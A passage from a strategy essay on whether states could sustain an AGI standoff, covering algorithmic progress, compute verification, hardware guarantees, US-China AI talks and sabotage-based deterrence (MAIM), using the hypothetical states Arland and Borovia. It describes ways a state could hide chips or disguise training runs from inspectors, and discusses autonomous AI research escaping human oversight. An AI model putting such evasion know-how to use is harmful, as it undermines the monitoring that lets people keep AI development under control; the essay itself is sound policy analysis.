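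A state that wanted an AGI as soon as possible would improve its algorithms before it started training. At the sixfold rate, Borovia would get an AGI soonest by spending about 19 months on better algorithms and then training for less than seven months. It would break the limit only during training. Until then, it would be doing research that a sincere state might also do to reduce the computing power its defensive system needs.

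Kaplan gives some support to the idea that algorithms matter this much, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The chips in the example could therefore train such a model every year. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks this is very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reader replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

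There is a good objection to the calculation, which is that a halt would slow research on algorithms too. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and Tadepalli uses a formula in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

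If an agreement cut computing power for research by 90 percent and left the number of researchers unchanged, progress would slow to about 35 percent of its former speed. Efficiency would improve 1.9-fold a year instead of sixfold, and a dash to AGI that started after two years would take almost three years instead of three months.

Some improvements may also be impossible to find without very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training only 1.1 times more efficient in a small run but 4 times more efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. States limited to small runs might never notice that such a technique was worth having. But Davidson thinks, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress, that such techniques probably don't slow self-improving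 AI significantly.

Tadepalli's formula also shows how the objection could fail. If Arland's AI agents increased its research labour tenfold, they would more than make up for the loss of nine-tenths of the computing power. The agents would need chips to run on, but the shield's chips may not be fully used at quiet times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In his model, this requires AI to take over more research tasks quickly enough and to do more research with each unit of computing power. He finds that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, while recent gains in research per unit of computing power are very close to the borderline. Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations. The exact number deserves little weight,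 but a limit on chips alone looks like a poor way to keep a standoff going for decades.

### What firms and ministries gain from each upgrade

Private companies would probably build and maintain most of the defensive systems, and they would earn little from a government that didn't upgrade. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first months of 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which companies use to build better models that bring in more revenue. A company that agreed to stop upgrading would give up that growth.

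Officials gain too, because a larger system brings a larger budget and more staff. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a related pressure, that a country's military-industrial complex may lobby its government for more military action. Even if neither the company nor the ministry wants AGI, the government will rely on their advice about whether the next upgrade is necessary, because they know more about this than anyone else.

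*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), models how such firms might behave. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same resources are spread over more firms, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes.

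In the model, firms in markets below a critical size also expect to gain from achieving AGI, while firms in larger markets race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good, much as states do in the "suicide region" of Tan's preemption game. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A generous defence budget could therefore make AGI safer in one country and more dangerous in another whose industry is organised differently.

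Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Arland could use all of these at home, for instance by giving the whole shield contract to one company and paying it for reliability instead of new abilities, but it would be harder to merge its programme with Borovia's. If the result about fragmentation also holds for states, it is worse for every state to build its own shield than for a few states to build shields and share them.

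### What slows the drift

Cost slows a defensive programme's move towards AGI, at least for a while. Without gains in efficiency, a state with a fixed number of chips accumulates computing power at a constant rate, and each large improvement takes longer than the last. A finance minister can refuse an upgrade because of its cost, whatever they think about AGI. Small states like Cassia may stop well short of AGI for this reason alone. But better algorithms also make each upgrade cheaper, so the objection gets weaker each year.

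Fear of losing control may be a stronger restraint. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", although his company would profit from going faster. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that if nobody knows how to control an AI, even a rational leader who is willing to take risks will put off using it. But they expect the first reliable methods of control to attract leaders who want to use AI to dominate others. Fear is also more likely to stop a state from activating a finished AGI than from gradually building one, because no single upgrade to the defensive system looks frightening.

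Public opposition has a similar weakness. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that democracies are not eager to hand government over to an AI, and that a project would harm itself by declaring that it aimed at world power. Voters can punish a government that announces it will activate AGI. They are much less likely to notice repeated renewals of a maintenance contract for hospital software, and a defence ministry can keep the details secret. In Lem's story, parliaments could slow the machines only while they still voted on the funding.

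Many governments may also be satisfied with narrow tools. Missile tracking needs speed and accuracy more than general intelligence. Backup generators and air filters don't need AI. A mathematical proof that a program is free of a certain flaw remains valid until somebody changes the program, however capable the attacker's next model is. The more Arland relies on defences like these, the less often it has to upgrade its shield to match somebody else's.

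## What rivals can verify and agree

Borovia can't watch every upgrade to Arland's shield. It can live with some ignorance, though, as long as it would notice a dash to AGI early enough to stop it:

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Nuclear inspectors already follow a rule like this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, estimates that a state could make bomb parts from separated plutonium within a few weeks. It therefore aims to notice within about a month if eight kilograms go missing. The 2015 agreement with Iran gave inspectors more time to detect a violation. Iran dismantled about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which by American estimates lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

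Suppose Borovia needs ten months for a dash, and Arland and its allies need four months to agree on a response and carry it out. Arland then has six months to notice. If its inspectors have a 20 percent chance of noticing each month, they have a 74 percent chance of noticing in time. If better algorithms shorten the dash to six months, Arland has only two months and a 36 percent chance. Once the dash takes less than four months, even immediate detection comes too late.

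### Chips and electricity

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and later visit the data centres to see whether they are there. They could also search satellite images for the power lines and waste heat of unregistered sites.

How well this works depends on how large a secret data centre has to be. Suppose again that training an AGI takes 10²⁷ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling, a state needs about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts to finish within a year. That is about as much electricity as 90,000 American homes use, and would be very hard to hide. But if algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a state that starts two years later needs only 2,200 chips and 3 megawatts, which is as much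 power as a large hospital can use.

A cheating state might also hide chips it already owned before the count began. Companies have sold millions of AI chips, and nobody has a complete list of where they are. Borovia could declare most of its stock and keep the rest in an undeclared warehouse, and an inspector who checked every declared site would find nothing wrong.

One remedy is to set the limit very low. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. A limit this low leaves a wide margin for better algorithms that need less computing power. But 16 such chips cost only about half a million dollars, so inspectors would also have to monitor many universities and ordinary companies.

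### Training runs

Even a complete count of the chips doesn't show what they are doing, but a data centre's electricity use gives some clues. When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, whereas a service for hospitals uses more power by day than at night. A state that cheats can blur the difference by running other work at the same time. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise even without this disguise, because the model spends much of this training attempting tasks, as it would in ordinary use.

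In *What Does it Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a better check. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, a short code that changes if the weights change. The owner would keep a full record of the training, including the data and the intermediate weights. Inspectors would take some chips, read the fingerprints and check that the record accounted for them. They could then rerun short stretches of the training to see whether each produced the next set of weights in the record. If 1 percent of the stretches were false, rerunning 300 at random would give the inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

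This works well for declared chips. Borovia could still train on undeclared ones, or split a forbidden training run into several that each looked small enough to be legal. Even an honest state would have reason to resist inspection, because inspectors who rerun its training learn how it builds its models.

### Stored weights and declared purposes

Inspectors cannot show that a state has no stored AGI, because the weights are easy to copy and hide. They can only look for the chips needed to run it. Twenty-five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold one copy of a two-terabyte model. Borovia could hide that many in a basement, although it would probably need thousands of chips to do the work of a large research staff.

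The best time to catch an AGI is therefore before or during its training. A standoff between stored AGIs would have to depend on trust, or on a belief that each side could respond to the other.

Borovia knows that Arland's shield is running, but it also wants to know what the shield is for. Inspectors could take a fingerprint of the approved weights. They could then feed a sample of the shield's recorded inputs to their own copy and compare its outputs with the shield's, which would reveal whether Arland had replaced the model with a more capable one. They could also test the approved weights on tasks a grid defender doesn't need to do, such as planning a naval campaign.

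That would check how general the shield was, but not whether Arland used it for defence or attack. Arland could also change the shield's instructions an hour after the inspectors left. To confirm the purpose, the inspectors would have to read the shield's logs, and they would learn from them which missiles it tends to miss. The two states might together build a sealed computer that read the logs and reported only whether it had found a violation, but they would have to agree on what counted as a violation.

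### Chips that check themselves

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a technology that could do much of this inspection continuously. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their work. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a small "guarantee processor" to an AI chip and puts it in an enclosure that resists tampering. The processor can make claims about what the chip has done or will do, and outsiders can verify them. An agreement based on flexHEGs would work roughly as follows:

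1. The rivals agree on a design. They could adapt an existing security chip, but manufacturers usually design those in a hurry and for lower stakes. They could also design one together and make each side justify every choice. If they trust each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two disagreed.
2. Factories make the devices under observation. Each bloc keeps people on site, an independent organisation tests every guarantee processor, and inspectors take about one finished device in a thousand for much more thorough tests.
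3. Buyers receive devices at random, so that nobody can steer a faulty batch to a chosen data centre.
4. The processor reports on the chip or enforces a rule. Arland's chips might certify that they had not taken part in a training run above the agreed limit, or refuse to start one. If somebody tampers with the device, it disables itself.
5. Intelligence agencies search for whatever the system misses, such as a secret chip factory.

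The sampling in the second step is good at catching large frauds. If Borovia slips 1,000 tampered devices into production, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. If it slips in the 79,000 needed for the training run above, they are practically certain to pick one. If it slips in ten, their chance is only 1 percent. Ten devices are far too few to train an AGI, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

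A chip that blocks a forbidden run cuts detection and response time almost to zero, because nobody has to meet to decide what to do. But a cheat would use chips without the device, either made in secret or left over from before the agreement, so states would have to register or retire the existing stock while new chips replaced it. Aarne and Petrie think states could introduce a basic version of the device fairly quickly but would need longer to reach a very high level of assurance. They are most cautious about the enclosure, because engineers understand physical defences less well than cryptography and can't prove them correct in the same way.

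Defence ministries would also object that a rival might hide a weakness in the guarantee processor. Such a weakness might let Borovia shut down the chips that run Arland's shield just before an attack. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting similar, subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Because of this danger, Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc design the processors that govern another's chips. Using two processors, one from each bloc, would prevent either bloc from cheating secretly. But if the device locks whenever the processors disagree, one bloc might be able to stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Arland might accept that risk in a research data centre but not in the one that tracks missiles, which Borovia most wants to inspect.

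### Showing restraint

Inspectors can discover what a state has, but its rivals also worry about what it would do with an AGI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to destroy other countries' independence, even if it could do so easily. They call this "trampling". They argue that showing restraint is in America's own interest, because a country that expects to be trampled may start a war to prevent it.

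They describe two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe, and call the first the power shift problem. Suppose that Arland would lose 5 in trade and reputation by breaking a public promise, and gain 60 by dominating Borovia. A peaceful Arland would make the promise and keep it, but an aggressive Arland would make the same promise, break it once its AGI was ready, and accept the loss of 5. Borovia therefore learns nothing from the promise unless the penalty for breaking it is greater than 60.

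The other problem, called type shift, is that a government's intentions can change. If each election has a 10 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of the next five will. Power might also change the intentions of the leaders who made the promise.

Patell and Guest consider many possible measures, some of which a rival would have more reason to believe than others. A public pledge is probably the weakest, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gains from it. Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI model should behave is also weak, because the owner can rewrite the documents and retrain the model. New rules on war powers, or on who may use the models inside government, would at least force an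 aggressive leader to get past other officials, but they would be only as durable as the institutions that enforce them.

The most convincing measures, which Patell and Guest call "foreclosure guarantees", would leave the United States unable to dominate anyone. Hardware that kept an AI from having certain capabilities might qualify if rivals could inspect it in advance. Some of their other ideas, including a form of escrow and AI systems that degrade automatically, are more speculative and depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

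A pledge could help even if a rival only half believes it, since the rival may also doubt that AGI would bring such dominance or that the United States will get there first. If the rival gives the pledge an even chance of holding, that halves its expected loss from domination, which reassures it as much as defences that halved the damage would.

These measures mostly bind the US government, even though private companies build the systems. Patell and Guest defend this focus because the government can buy what the companies make, and because rivals may not see much difference between the government and the companies. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

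This kind of restraint does not limit AGI itself, so the United States could keep every promise in the paper and still activate an AGI. It would still make coming second in a race to AGI less frightening, which would help keep a standoff stable.

### Whether it helps to know how close a rival is

Inspections could also make matters worse. In *Racing to the Precipice*, which first appeared in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI is safe. In this model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

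Take two teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster, and let each team's capability be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The model then gives these results:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both | 42% |

When each side knows both sides' capabilities, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 1 or more, it can be fully cautious. If it is ahead by 0.1, its caution is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 percent. This knowledge is therefore most harmful when rivals are nearly level, like Arland and Borovia, and can be reassuring when one is far ahead.

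Openness seems to help in some circumstances and harm in others. In the later model that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager present in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race. Tan expects monitoring to calm rivals early on and alarm them near the finish.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team has already decided to race, but Arland mainly needs to know whether Borovia is racing at all. Evidence that Borovia has not started training makes it safer for Arland to wait, whereas a detailed account of Borovia's latest algorithms might show only that Borovia could finish in three months. An agreement could therefore require reports on whether each state was within the limit, but not on how good its research was. However, inspectors need some idea of the research to know how short breakout time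 has become. One compromise would be to share this information only with the inspectors, who would lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Restraint by the United States and China would matter most. Their presidents met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). He described the guardrails as "standard" when asked which ones he meant.

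The two concrete steps from the September meeting were a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the wording does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

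The Chinese Foreign Ministry's record of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), is friendly and general. Xi said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI "must be kept under human control". He did not propose a limit on computing power or on what models can do. A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

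On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and set up the direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

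Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish joint "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not specify them. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

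The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

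Bessent may still be right about what the presidents told each other. The two countries agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and his version would extend that principle to military AI. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Human involvement could mean that a general studies each strike for an hour before approving it, or that he approves a thousand strikes with one click.

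The two governments have announced nothing that limits how capable either country's AI may become. Their promise about military decisions restricts what an AI may do without permission, and an administrator can remove that kind of restriction in minutes. Lonergan (2026) similarly writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September measures would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and that they come with no means of verification or enforcement. She regards them as confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and avoid accidental escalation.

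Such measures can be useful. If Borovia's electricity use jumps because it has extended its shield to more hospitals, it can call Arland the same day and explain. But Borovia would give the same explanation if it were secretly training an AGI. In the stag hunt, even a state that has decided to activate its system does better if its rival waits, so it wants the rival to believe that it is waiting too. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises convey little in games like this. A call would help much more if Borovia also let Arland's inspectors see the part of the data centre that serves the hospitals.

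### A deal backed by trade

The two governments could go further and agree to slow down. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not sign such a "pacing" deal if it keeps China permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, an approach they call "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

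Advanced chips are the most obvious thing for the United States to restrict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its limits on China's access to them, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent says that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, the United States will have some leverage for years, but that leverage will shrink a little whenever China opens a better factory.

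A threat also works only if the other side can avoid it by cooperating. If the United States means to restrict chips whatever China does, China gains nothing by slowing down. The United States would have to offer to relax its limits in return for a deal, but more chips would shorten China's breakout time. If they doubled China's computing power, a dash that would have taken a year would take six months. FlexHEGs could ease this problem, because the United States could offer chips that can't be used for a forbidden run. China would want the same devices in American data centres, and some assurance that nobody in Washington could switch off the chips in China.

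China has similar leverage, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that many electronics and weapons manufacturers need. Each country could punish the other for going faster than agreed. That threat might be enough to enforce a deal about pace, because a violation could take years to bring much advantage and the punishment would have time to hurt the violator. But such a deal still leads to AGI eventually, and it would have to become much stricter to support a permanent standoff.

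Trade restrictions are also poorly suited to stopping a dash, because they cut off future chips but leave installed ones running. If Borovia already had the 79,000 chips it needed, Arland could ban all further sales on the first day of training and Borovia would still finish on time. Arland would need a faster response, such as sabotage, which is the one strategists discuss most.

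## Whether threats of sabotage can hold states back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deterrence by sabotage. The plan is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

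### How MAIM would work

The United States and China would threaten to sabotage each other's superintelligence projects, and Russia might threaten both. A rival has reason to act because a successful project may let its owner dominate everyone else. The owner could also lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, so even a rival that trusts the owner's intentions may want to stop the project.

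The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. A recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and people would have little oversight of the systems it produced.

Rivals would respond with an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side a chance to back down at each one. They would start with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and might end by attacking targets unrelated to AI.

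Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemption. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, therefore doesn't require a state to be able to survive a first strike, or a victim to know who attacked it. A government may hold back because it expects somebody to sabotage its project, even if it can't tell who.

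Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone planned it, and they propose several ways to make the situation steadier:

- States would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable and how they would escalate.
- They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
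- They would accept inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran a consumer chatbot.
- They might eventually install off-switches that several states controlled jointly.

MAIM's designers intend the standoff to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it would hold "for some years", until states could move to a more stable arrangement with better verification. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to end with a slow intelligence recursion that several countries jointly supervise, so somebody eventually builds superintelligence in their good outcome too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect a deterrence regime to be temporary, but because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects harder to find and stop.

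### Using sabotage to enforce a standoff

In a standoff without threats, Arland leaves AGI off because it thinks waiting is better for Arland. Under MAIM, Arland might badly want to activate AGI and hold back only because it expects sabotage to make the attempt fail. States under MAIM can also keep improving their AI, as long as none makes a bid for dominance. Arland and Borovia could combine the two approaches by agreeing not to activate AGI and threatening to sabotage whoever breaks the agreement.

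The threat of sabotage would let states hold back with less trust in each other. In the stag hunt with a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, Arland had to be 81 percent sure that Borovia would wait. If Arland had an even chance of stopping any attempt by Borovia, it would need to be only 63 percent sure.

Sabotage could even keep the peace when the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that activates alone then gains 0.50 on average, if winning is worth 1. Suppose that sabotage stops a bid with probability s, and that a state whose bid fails loses c. Activating alone no longer pays if

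s × c > (1 − s) × 0.50.

Sabotage has to succeed more than a third of the time if c is 1, more than two-thirds of the time if c is 0.25, and every time if c is 0. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raise this problem in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that obeys the threat gives up its programme, which is the most it could lose by defying the threat, so it may as well try.

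Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses inspections, it shows its rivals what it is planning, and they can prepare harsher measures. This is fair, but those harsher measures probably account for most of c. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes between making a project fail and punishing the state behind it. Strategists often consider threats of punishment less stable, because carrying them out means attacking something other than the project.

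### How little time there is to act

Sabotage has a reasonable chance of working against a training run, because Arland has a target and months to attack it. With a stored AGI, Arland would have only a few hours to notice that staff were loading it, decide to attack and succeed.

Arland might still have time to stop Borovia's AGI after it is switched on, because a running AGI does not dominate the world immediately. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence. If Borovia's AGI needs nine months, and Arland takes four months to notice and one to respond, Arland has four months to spare. But Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would be too fast for anyone to identify and stop. If it took three weeks, Arland would be too late. Borovia's AGI could also use the time to strengthen its data centres' defences,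 so Arland would want to attack as early as possible, when its evidence is weakest.

States would therefore find it very hard to enforce a standoff that let them store finished AGIs and threatened sabotage only when one was switched on. MIRI suggests setting the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see this activity and would have more time to act, but the limit would delay some of AI's other benefits. The suggestion is close to a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

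A further problem is that the states' defensive systems make cyberattacks harder. Arland's shield finds and repairs flaws in Arland's software, including in its data centres. The better it does this, the less Borovia can rely on a cyberattack to stop a bid for AGI, and the sooner Borovia would have to consider missiles. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, while Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient.

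Arland could compromise by protecting its hospitals and power grid and leaving its largest AI data centres exposed. IAPS lists a similar measure for those who favour MAIM. They could stop short of the highest level of security so that rivals can see into AI projects and sabotage them without missiles. But the shield also runs in a data centre, and a criminal gang can use the same security gaps as Borovia. Arland would have to run its shield on separate, well-protected chips and persuade Borovia that nobody would train an AGI on them.

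### Whether rivals would notice

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. They would mostly count chips, data centres and computing power, but a new algorithm may matter just as much and is much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that cost considerably less than its American counterparts. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, and spies would have to follow work in many laboratories at once.

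Monitoring rivals more closely is dangerous, because a spy who can tell how advanced a rival's AI work is can often steal it. The rival also has good reason to spread false information about its progress, since looking harmless protects it from sabotage.

Arnold describes a false alarm in which China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence and attacks. Missing a real attempt could be worse for the state that misses it, because its rival would pull ahead. A frightened government may therefore prefer to attack on weak evidence, and its rival may expect this and attack first, as in Schelling's example of the burglar and the householder.

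Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. Even without MAIM, they argue, rivals who could not see each other's projects would be tempted to attack, and would have fewer ways to avoid a mistake. They also expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, since doing so makes them less likely to be attacked by mistake.

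Abecassis finds this circular. Arland can't credibly threaten to attack a forbidden project that it can't see, and it can't see the project until the threat has forced Borovia to admit inspectors. If it relied on threats alone, Arland would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, and Borovia would probably regard that as blackmail.

Arland and Borovia could avoid the circle if they agreed on inspections at the start, when neither was close to activating its system. Each could then threaten to sabotage the other for expelling inspectors, an act that is easy to detect. The threat would still do little about a hidden project in a country that kept admitting inspectors.

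### Where to draw the line

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to use "salami slicing", advancing so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. For example, Borovia might let AI do half of its AI research this year, 60 percent next year and 70 percent the year after. If Arland attacked at 70 percent, it would have to explain why it was risking a war over that level when it had accepted 60 percent.

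Hendrycks and Khoja most firmly defend drawing the line at a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. They say that disrupting it would clearly be justified. But a company could keep a few people in the process and deny that its research was fully autonomous, and a foreign government would have trouble telling when those people's contribution had become a formality.

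Abecassis adds that a general model can get better at AI research without anyone intending it. A developer may only want a better programming assistant. Even developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and a rival relying on spies would know still less.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out how destructive it would have to be. In a similar example from IAPS, nobody has announced exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never shot at all. Early, mild sabotage can also show a rival that it is getting close to the red line.

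Ambiguity probably works better against large, sudden steps than against small ones. It also works best when both sides know roughly what the ambiguity is about. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that threatening sabotage at a vacuous threshold "like 'AGI'" would not shape a rival's expectations effectively. This is a serious problem for the standoff, because AGI is the line every state has promised not to cross. Arland and Borovia would have to replace it with something more specific, such as a limit on training or a ban on letting AI design its successors.

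### Rebuilding, dispersing and copying

Sabotage may delay a project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In exercises he has taken part in, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed development and never stopped it. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a few months' delay would achieve much.

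A delay can be valuable if states use it to negotiate or to make AI safer, but it is less useful in a standoff with no end date. If Arland can sabotage Borovia's project once a year, and each act of sabotage sets the project back three months, a three-year project takes four years.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild a damaged data centre, move training to another site, divide it among many sites or put its chips underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think all this would be slow and costly. Advanced projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and rivals could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This was a strong reply in 2025, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve and projects need fewer chips.

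Stored models are even harder to sabotage, because copies are easy to hide, so Borovia would do better to attack the chips that run them. IAPS mentions that a rival could also tamper with a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. Arland might then be afraid to use its own AGI in a war. The claim could be especially effective against a stored model, since Arland would have to run the AGI to check whether it still behaved as intended.

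Copying can also make sabotage less necessary. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a rival's weights is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. The theft might calm a frightened Borovia, which would no longer expect Arland to dominate it. But two states would then have an AGI instead of one, and the risk of an accident would double.

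### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Mowshowitz thinks MAIM works only if its logic is common knowledge. Each major power must believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop a bid for it, and that this action would either succeed or lead to total war. He worries about a threat that is "real but not believed". North Korea built nuclear weapons, correctly assuming that nobody would go far enough to prevent it, and superintelligence is a much vaguer danger than a bomb.

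*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons both to doubt and to fear that a state would start a preventive war to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. Leaders who have never seen one may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely once an intelligence explosion was plainly under way. By then, Arland could convince Borovia much more easily that its threat was real, but Arland would have much less time to carry it out.

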